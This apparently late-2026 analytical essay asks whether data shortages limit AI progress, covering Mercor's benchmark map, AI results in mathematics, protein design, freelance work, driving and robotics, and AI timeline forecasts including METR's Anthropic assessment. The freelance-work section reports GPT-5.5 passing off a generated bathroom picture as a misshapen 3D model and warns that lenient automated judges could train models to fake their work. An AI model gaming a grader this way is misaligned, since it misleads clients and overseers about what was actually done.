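Mercor has also tried to measure how much of the economy AI tests cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses 29 benchmarks that test realistic work and that the best models haven't yet mastered. A language model matched each test prompt to tasks in the O*NET database of occupations, and human experts checked a sample of the matches. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it.

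By this measure, 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. The share varies widely between job families.

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | All occupations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 | 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 | 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 | 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 | 62 | 15% |
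| Healthcare practitioners | 12 | 89 | 13% |

Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. Coverage is usually thin even in the 208 covered occupations, averaging four or five tasks out of a typical 20. In total, the benchmarks cover 924 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Among tasks that AI could plausibly help with, benchmarks are more likely to cover those in occupations with a larger total wage bill. They test lawyers' work heavily but barely test that of legal secretaries and court clerks, though AI could affect those jobs just as much. If companies choose training data in the same way, occupations with smaller wage bills will get data later, or depend on skills that models learn from data on the larger ones.

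The map counts tests, not training data, so it is only a rough guide to what companies have bought. A company may own thousands of private tasks in a field that has no public benchmark. Mercor also left out tests that models already pass, limited the number of benchmarks in each job family and included only a small selection of existing benchmarks, which all make coverage look lower than it is. Mercor calls the results provisional. It also sells the tests that would fill the gaps, so it profits if readers worry about them.

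Filling them wouldn't cost much by the standards of frontier AI companies. At 40 hours a task and $150 an hour, 1,000 tasks for each of the 923 occupations would cost about $5.5 billion, a little over half of what Anthropic spends on computation and infrastructure in a quarter. Even recording every occupation, as Davidson's plan would require, would cost about $32 billion, less than a year of that spending. The 1,000 tasks per occupation would take about 37 million hours, or roughly 18,000 people working full-time for a year. Mercor alone already pays 30,000 contractors a day, though many may work only part-time.

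Such a purchase would still leave out much of the work in occupations such as nursing and plumbing, because computers can't easily simulate it. It would also include only 40,000 hours of expert work per occupation, far below Reed's guess of tens of billions for programming. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a model trained on the new tasks would already have learned a good deal about most occupations from the web. But the gap is so wide that 1,000 tasks could teach a model an occupation only if it already had nearly all the necessary skill from earlier training, or if it learned far more from each task than today's models do.

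## What AI has achieved in fields with different kinds of data

If data limits what AI can do, AI should have got furthest in the fields with the most data. Two features of a field matter here. If results are easy to check, a model can practise without a person grading each attempt. If there are records of the work itself, not just finished products or commentary, the model can learn from them before it starts practising. The table compares six fields as of early December 2026.

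| Field | Can anyone check results cheaply? | Is there a record of the work itself? | What AI has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, with proof checkers | Yes, in published proofs, though not the failed attempts | Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture |
| Programming | Mostly, though tests miss poor quality | Yes, in code and its edit history | 49.1% on a benchmark built from maintainers' standards |
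| Protein design | Partly, as software can screen designs before lab tests | Yes, in natural sequences and measured structures | 10.9% of one model's designs bound to their targets |
| Freelance projects | No, people have to judge them | Rarely, beyond the finished product | 41.3% of projects at least as good as a professional's |
| City driving | Only slowly, because serious crashes are rare | Yes, as the cars record every trip | Over half a million driverless rides a week |
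| Robotics | Partly, in simulation | Little, so people have to create it | No reliable open-ended work |

The programming score is Fable 5.2's result on FrontierCode 2.0, as reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It is a few points above the best score at the benchmark's launch in October.

### Mathematics

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, followed a day later. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI released the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

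On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof checkers.

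Except possibly for the Riemann hypothesis, no expert could have demonstrated these proofs to a model, because no expert had them. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft of a Riemann proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. Alpöge also guided some of the AI-assisted work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how he moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the Riemann proof is better evidence of what a model can do with an expert's research taste than of whether the model has such taste itself.

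Both proofs depended on a very good verifier. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. People only have to make sure that the theorem is stated correctly. They don't have to read the proof, which would take more than a year and a half at a line a second for eight hours a day.

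But mathematics also has an enormous human literature, and a published proof records more of the work behind it than a finished building or a signed contract does. So Reed could credit the literature for AI's progress in mathematics, and Davidson could credit practice that goes beyond anything in it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a field with a checker but no literature, or one with a literature but no checker.

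If Williams is right about how much Lean exists, the model behind the Riemann proof had few human examples in that format to learn from. It could draw on ordinary mathematical writing and programming, and the checker could correct its errors. This is limited evidence that a company short of data in one format may not need much more of it if the subject is well covered in another.

Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the proof for people to read. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The theorem and the literature behind it were the same, but no program can check whether an explanation is clear. The proof's length may be the main reason for the failure, but this is about as close as mathematics comes to showing what a model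 loses without a verifier.

The proof may also be relevant to Reed's claim to Transformer that new paradigms are "probably precisely the kind of thing" an automated researcher won't be so good at. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude's proof contains either, Reed's claim looks weaker, but nobody can tell yet because mathematicians haven't extracted the ideas from the code.

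### Protein design

Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body. To design a small protein that does this, a researcher chooses a shape that should fit the target, finds a chain of amino acids that will fold into that shape, and decides which candidates to make in a laboratory.

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models can design both protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. In the main laboratory test, however, GPT-6.2 supplied only the structures. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, found the amino-acid sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*). OpenAI's partner Onava then made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

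A success rate of 10.9% is useful because a laboratory can test many designs and may need only one that works. If every design had that chance, a batch of 30 would contain at least one binder 97% of the time. But more than half of the successes were for a single target, and another of the five targets had only one success. If OpenAI tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate for that last target was about 1.6%, and a batch of 30 would produce a binder only 37% of the time. Binding is only the start of making a medicine, and OpenAI hasn't yet tested whether these proteins do anything useful once they bind.

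Specialised tools still seem to do better. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. The experiments used different targets, so the comparison is rough.

Earlier, in August, Anthropic had Claude choose and run the specialised models instead of replacing one of them. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that two outside laboratories tested 1,320 protein designs and 354 (27%) bound, with at least one success for 14 of 15 targets. Two of the targets came from design competitions so recent that they were very unlikely to have been in Claude's training data.

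*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a single prompt that contained the working knowledge of a design campaign and left Claude to choose where on each target to bind and what to build. Claude therefore got its expertise in running a campaign from one document rather than thousands of demonstrations. This fits Davidson's hope that AI will learn new work by reading, but protein design has a large scientific literature and good software already trained on an enormous amount of data.

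The protein-folding model ESMFold2 builds on a model trained on billions of proteins from across the tree of life, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*. Evolution produced those sequences, and people only had to collect and read them. Fields such as insurance have no comparable natural source of data, because people write the policies.

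OpenAI's computer tests suggest where a general model can do without this data. GPT-6.2 scored 93% on predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, against 50% for the specialised system DiffDock-L. An unreleased OpenAI model was tested on designing a protein around a required structural feature, and 43.7% of its designs met the requirement, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on that task. But OpenAI's best internal model averaged only 0.38 on predicting a whole structure from a sequence alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

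Skill in geometry and programming probably carries over to fitting one shape against another. Predicting how a chain of amino acids folds depends on regularities that scientists found by studying huge numbers of proteins, and reading about proteins doesn't seem to replace studying the proteins themselves. OpenAI warns that some scores may be higher because the model remembered the test structures, which were public. That makes the good results less convincing, but it strengthens the case that the low score of 0.38 reflects a real weakness.

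### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The projects include work in architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total and collected from 358 freelancers. According to Scale, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

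When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Most of this work has no equivalent of GitHub. An architect's portfolio, for example, contains drawings but no record of how the architect made them. On Reed's account, AI should have improved slowly at this work, so it matters whether the gain came from data that companies bought, skills that models learned elsewhere, or something else.

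Purchased data is a plausible explanation. In the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that companies can add common office tasks to the training data, and that it doesn't matter much if models learn them inefficiently. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a company pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Mercor's sales to AI companies also rose steeply during the same months.

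Transfer is plausible too, because a small improvement in general reliability can greatly increase the number of acceptable projects. Suppose a project has ten requirements, the client rejects it if any one fails, and the agent meets each with probability *q*, independently of the others:

share of projects accepted = *q*^10

The share is 2.5% when *q* is 0.69 and 41.3% when *q* is 0.92, so the index would rise more than sixteenfold if an agent got only about a third better at each part of the job. Surge's models learned to check their work and finish what they started, and they kept doing so in fields they hadn't trained in. Habits like these could produce much of that improvement without any data on architecture. In reality the requirements aren't independent, and some projects fail because the agent lacks a skill altogether.

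Differences between models from the same company also suggest that data isn't the whole explanation. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.2 about twice as high as Opus 5.5. Anthropic has little reason to withhold purchased data from one of its own models. If the models in each pair learned from roughly the same purchased data, the gap must come mostly from something else, such as model size or the amount of reasoning.

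Some of the rise came from changes to the test setup rather than from training. For the later tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was satisfied. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount. The center found that the critic improved results, but it hasn't measured how much each change contributed to the gain.

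The gains most likely came from both bought data and transfer. An agent that has practised opening files, using menus and checking results in simulated accounting software could use the same skills in an animation program. Published scores for each type of project would help test this. If the gains were concentrated in the types of work for which companies buy the most data, transfer would look less important.

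The index also shows how much harder progress is to measure without an easy check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the finished files and compared them with the professional's. The center had adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older AI models, but on newer ones it accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D model and looking at it, which takes computer skills that agents still lack. A company that used such a judge for RL would risk training its AI models to fake pictures of their work.

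The projects leave out much of what ordinary jobs involve, since each comes with a brief, the necessary files and a clear end. A freelancer doesn't need to know which colleague to ask or why the last attempt failed. Success rates usually fall as programming tasks get longer, but that didn't happen with these projects. Difficulty seems to depend more on the kind of work than on its length, and the agents that the center tested failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

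### Driving

Driving has the opposite problem to most office work, because the cars record everything but can't be allowed to practise freely. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's own estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 270 million miles would take about 13.5 million hours, while a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cars were already good enough to carry passengers when they drove these miles.

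The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as a warning about other fields. According to Transformer's summary of their argument, developers improved the cars through repeated practice, somewhat as DeepMind improved AlphaZero, but it took decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each version can learn from the last. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, whereas a car company has to show that one version is safe before it can send the next onto more roads, where it will encounter the situations it still needs to learn about.

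Statistics explain part of the delay. If human drivers have a certain kind of fatal crash once in 100 million miles, a fleet that is no safer has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without one. That chance falls to 5% only after 300 million miles, which is more than Waymo's driverless total up to June, and a major change to the software could in principle restart the count. Companies learn faster from near misses and simulations, but these are useful only if they resemble the crashes that matter.

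Rare situations still cause trouble for Waymo's cars. On 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars were still running on city streets as of 18 November. Most people would know to stop behind a line of police cars across a freeway even if they had never seen one, but Waymo's system had evidently not learned this from millions of hours on the road.

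Davidson could reply that self-driving cars took so long to develop because they learn inefficiently, and that a system that learned like a teenager would need far fewer rounds of testing. More efficient learning would help the system learn to drive, but it wouldn't help prove that the system is safe. Examiners license a teenager after a short test because they have long experience of how people who pass go on to drive, and they would have no such experience with a new kind of learner.

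The argument is strong for surgery, aviation and power grids, where a bad attempt can kill someone. It is weaker where mistakes can be caught in time or do no harm. An AI can safely make mistakes in drafting a tax return if an accountant checks each draft before filing it. The freelance index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months partly because a failed animation harms nobody.

### Robotics

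Robotics has little recorded human data and few easy ways to check a robot's work. Few people have recorded the forces and finger movements they use to load a dishwasher, so companies have to pay people to operate robots by remote control. The millions of hours of data that Patel cites have not been enough for robots to do open-ended work.

Even millions of hours of robot demonstrations is a small amount of data compared with what language models have learned from. Reading 10 trillion tokens of text aloud at 150 words a minute would take roughly 800 million hours. If robotics companies have 5 million hours of demonstrations, they have less than a hundredth as much. An hour of robot movement contains more raw detail than an hour of speech, but most of that detail concerns one robot in one room. Robots may therefore improve as suddenly as language models did once companies have collected much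 more data, but it is equally possible that the hours needed will cost more than anyone can afford.

General models have begun to help. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Circuit design, however, relies on written knowledge and doesn't involve handling objects. It would be strong evidence for Davidson's view if a model that had never handled anything could soon teach a robot to clear an unfamiliar kitchen after a few hours of practice, but no such result has appeared so far.

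### How well the results fit each view

Reed expects AI to be strongest in fields where records of the work exist or where deployment produces them, and weakest elsewhere. The table broadly fits this pattern, but Davidson expects the same pattern until AI finds better ways to learn, so this fit in 2026 doesn't favour either view. A better test is how quickly AI improves in fields with poor records, and whether each new field needs less data than the one before.

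On that test, freelance work poses a problem for Reed's argument. If transfer produced most of the gain, models need less data on each kind of work than he supposes. If purchased data did, companies can get that data without first deploying AI across the economy, which he thinks they can't do for most tasks. His best reply is that self-contained projects are the easy part of a job, and that the rest will depend on knowledge held inside each firm.

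The evidence from robotics and driving fits Davidson's forecast less well. The Transformer, one of his examples of a method that carries over to new fields, still needs vast numbers of demonstrations to control robots. Success in mathematics hasn't brought general competence either. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Davidson can answer that his forecast concerns AI after an intelligence explosion, which hasn't happened. That answer is fair, but it also means that little of the current evidence could count against his forecast.

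Another weakness of comparing fields is that companies train hardest where data is easy to get and results are easy to score. Programming has good data, but it also has eager customers and developers who use the product themselves. If AI companies had invested as much in architecture, the gap between it and programming might be much smaller. Some fields also face obstacles outside training. Robots need better hands as well as better training, and regulators can stop self-driving cars from operating, a constraint that mathematical proofs don't face.

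Effort can't be the whole explanation, since companies have also spent heavily on robots and self-driving cars, with slower results. Moonshot's removal of hacking data is more informative than most comparisons between fields, because it changed the data on one skill within a single model. Elsewhere, it is hard to tell whether AI does poorly at a task because the task is difficult or because developers have neglected it. Poor results on a legal secretary's tasks, for example, might mean only that nobody had yet trained a model to do them.

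Experts have also been bad at judging which achievements are far off. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, and forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them by the end of 2026. They were wrong about mathematics, a field with excellent data and an almost perfect verifier, where rapid progress should have been easiest to foresee.

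## What each view implies for dates

The date when AI can do most economically valuable work depends on three durations:

date = today + automation time + search time + job-learning time

Automation time is how long AI companies need to automate AI research. Search time is how long the automated researchers then take to find a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. Job-learning time is how long AIs using that method need to master most occupations. These durations match the three phases in Davidson's essay, and a shortage of data could lengthen any of them.

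| Forecaster | What a data shortage lengthens | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | All three durations | Automation: perhaps a lot, no figure. Search: at most about double. Job learning: still within about a year in competitive industries |
| Reed | All three durations | Several years of friction, then however long deployment takes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Job learning | Decades in the case of self-driving cars |
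| Patel | Search and job learning | Five to ten years in his 2025 view. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | None explicitly | No separate allowance |

Patel's new forecast leaves at most four years for all three durations combined. He still thinks today's models learn badly, so he must expect automated research to fix that quickly or to get around it.

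### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later explained that 2027 was the year they thought most likely and that their median dates were somewhat later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its dates both earlier and later.

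*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, which would put the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

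The group changed its forecasting method in August, though its dates hardly moved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had come to distrust forecasts based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, because nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, assuming that the speed-up factor minus one doubles at regular intervals. Programmers who work 1.5 times as fast today would then work twice as fast after one interval and three times as fast after two.

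The November forecast was a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

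They used six methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
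| Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |

The February date gets later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. Several of the six methods depend on figures from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought it was urgent, and they warn of possible errors in the modelling, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions. They also couldn't settle why their earlier model had been wrong. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of that model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, which they now think is happening.

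In Lifland and colleagues' summary, none of the six methods takes the supply of data as an input. Most extend a trend in what AI can do or in how much it helps researchers. Companies kept those trends going partly by buying environments and expert work, so extending them assumes that enough new data will keep arriving, whether people or AIs produce it. Bradley objects to this assumption.

For a forecast that reaches only to 2027, this is a mild assumption about AI research itself, where companies can collect data from their own staff. Progress can also stay on trend despite a data shortage. In the Forethought essay, Davidson points out that a lack of good internet text held AI back in 2025, but the overall pace of progress held because companies turned to RL.

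The assumption matters much more for the forecast about white-collar work. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in September 2027, search time and job-learning time could total only about four months for that forecast to come true before 2028. Davidson allows up to a year for job learning alone. The forecast is less bold if being able to do a job includes being able to learn it in the first few days, as a good new employee might.

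### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the November forecast more than anything else. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from the company. They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

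Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the benchmark figures behind this judgement. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

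METR's estimate also depends on which companies are included, and it drops to 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

METR estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure subjective and very uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland and colleagues turn METR's two estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which roughly matches crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

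Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats those answers as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 suggests that much of research consists of waiting for results or choosing what to try next.

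Even a true doubling might not extend to fields without tests. The index measures only its own tasks, most of which companies can specify, score and train for. According to Mercor's map, demanding benchmarks cover about 5% of the tasks in the US database of occupations. If progress doubled on those and stayed the same on the other 95%, average progress across all tasks would rise by only 5%. Transfer to the other tasks would raise that figure by an amount the index can't measure.

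METR's later work suggests that the gains are uneven. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

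Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this failure is also evidence about automation time. It is a reason to doubt the earliest dates in the AI Futures Project's table, though models have often gone from useless to competent at a task within a year.

### An illustration with both views

The dates below assume that AI companies automate AI research at the end of 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. They are illustrative, not anyone's forecast. Davidson imagines an explosion that compresses many years of progress into one, so his search time is one year, or two if data shortages double it. Reed's several years of friction are taken as four and added to the same one-year search. He gives no figure for deployment, so the table includes three possible figures.

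| Case | Search time | Job-learning time | AI masters most occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, no delay in the search | 1 year | 1 year | End of 2029 |
| Davidson, search time doubled | 2 years | 1 year | End of 2030 |
| Reed, fast deployment | 5 years | 3 years | End of 2035 |
| Reed, medium deployment | 5 years | 10 years | End of 2042 |
| Reed, slow deployment | 5 years | 20 years | End of 2052 |

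Davidson's slower case and Reed's medium case are 12 years apart. Davidson's date would move from 2030 to 2033 with Reed's search time, or to 2039 with Reed's job-learning time. Job learning therefore accounts for nine of the 12 years and the search for three. If companies automated AI research two years later, every date would also be two years later, so the gap would stay the same.

Simply adding the search time and the deployment time makes Reed's dates somewhat too late, because companies are already deploying AI and will collect data during the search. If five years of deployment during the search were half as useful as five years after it, they would save two and a half years, and the medium case would end in mid-2040.

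The durations also depend on each other, because a better learner needs less data for each job. As a rough approximation:

job-learning time = *H* / (*k* × *R*)

Here *H* is the hours of experience that today's methods would need to learn an occupation, *k* is how many times more efficient the new learner is, and *R* is the hours of experience that companies collect each year. We assume *H* is 20 billion hours, in line with Reed's guess for programming. Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people in each occupation would yield about 2 million hours a year. An AI that worked alongside 100,000 people in the occupation could collect about 100 times as much.

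| Efficiency gain (*k*) | Recording 1,000 people | Working alongside 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 4 days |

With recordings alone, making a learner ten times as efficient cuts the wait from ten years to one. A company with a learner in the middle row might therefore do better to keep searching for a more efficient one. If another year of research achieved that tenfold gain, the company would finish in two years instead of ten.

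Wide deployment can make up for a less efficient learner, which supports Reed's emphasis on deployment. But it also means that deployment needn't take decades if firms adopt AI quickly. The shortest times in the table aren't realistic, because extra recordings can't make slow results arrive sooner and many occupations employ far fewer than 100,000 people.

### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

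| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
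| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics and programming, where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. These errors are a good reason to expect a shorter automation time than most people do, because AI research is largely mathematics and code.

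They are a weaker reason to expect short job-learning times. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have changed GDP or employment much, which both Davidson and Reed would expect before efficient learners exist. Revenue is harder for Reed to explain, because customers pay for work they find useful, regardless of benchmark results. Even *AI 2027*, with its unusually fast scenario, projected annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

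Todd attributes part of his error to how he interpreted low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The freelance index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is about four doublings. A very low score on some neglected kind of work therefore doesn't mean AI is decades away from doing it well.

In 2025, a critic of *AI 2027* argued that an AI able to run a six-month software project would have to learn from records of whole projects, including drafts, failed experiments and feedback. Hardly any such records are public. The critic expected that companies would have to collect them by hand, which could delay a superhuman coder by a few years to several decades.

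There is no sign of a stall so far. In early 2025, METR found that the best model could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. By April 2026, models had reached three hours. That 12-fold increase implies a doubling about every three and a half months, compared with METR's average of seven months over earlier years. Todd expected six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track.

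But six months of work is about 1,000 hours, more than eight doublings beyond three hours. Reaching it would take until autumn 2028 at the recent rate and until early 2031 at the older one. The critic's main claim concerns projects of that length, so nobody has tested it yet. Part of the reasoning already looks doubtful. The critic compared training on short records to teaching a model three-word phrases and expecting it to write paragraphs, but in Surge's experiment, practice on much shorter tasks helped a model complete programs that take hours to build.

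Several unresolved forecasts would test different parts of the sum. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher tests automation time and will prove right or wrong by the end of 2027. Its forecast for white-collar work and Patel's forecast for 2030 each test all three durations together. Patel has also made a bet about demand for software engineers in 2028. Programming has the best data of any occupation, so if AI hasn't replaced much of programmers' work by then, short job-learning times elsewhere will look unlikely. Todd's forecast that AI will assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027 tests more directly how fast AI is spreading.

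### Time to prepare

A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031. In Davidson's slower case, AI would have mastered most occupations by 2030, probably including the one she trained for. In Reed's medium case, that would happen in about 2042, after she had worked for about 11 years. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would get an average date of 2036, but a government that planned for 2036 would be six years late in Davidson's case and six years early in Reed's.

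A data shortage would also give more time to prepare for some dangers than for others. Lifland and colleagues worry most about the superhuman AI researcher. They say companies are not on track to align one with human intentions, and that China could probably steal the method for training it and perhaps the model too. They want companies to pause or slow down, ideally under an international agreement. A data shortage that affects only other occupations would not delay these risks. A long job-learning time would mainly help with unemployment, retraining and taxation, while a long automation time would also give more time to deal with the risks from the AI researcher.

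The people who expect the fastest progress also tend to be the most worried, so some of them would welcome a data shortage. After Kokotajlo pushed his dates back by a few years, he said it felt like getting "a better prognosis from my doctor", Transformer reports. He has since moved them earlier again. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, responded to slower progress by saying "Thank God we have more time."

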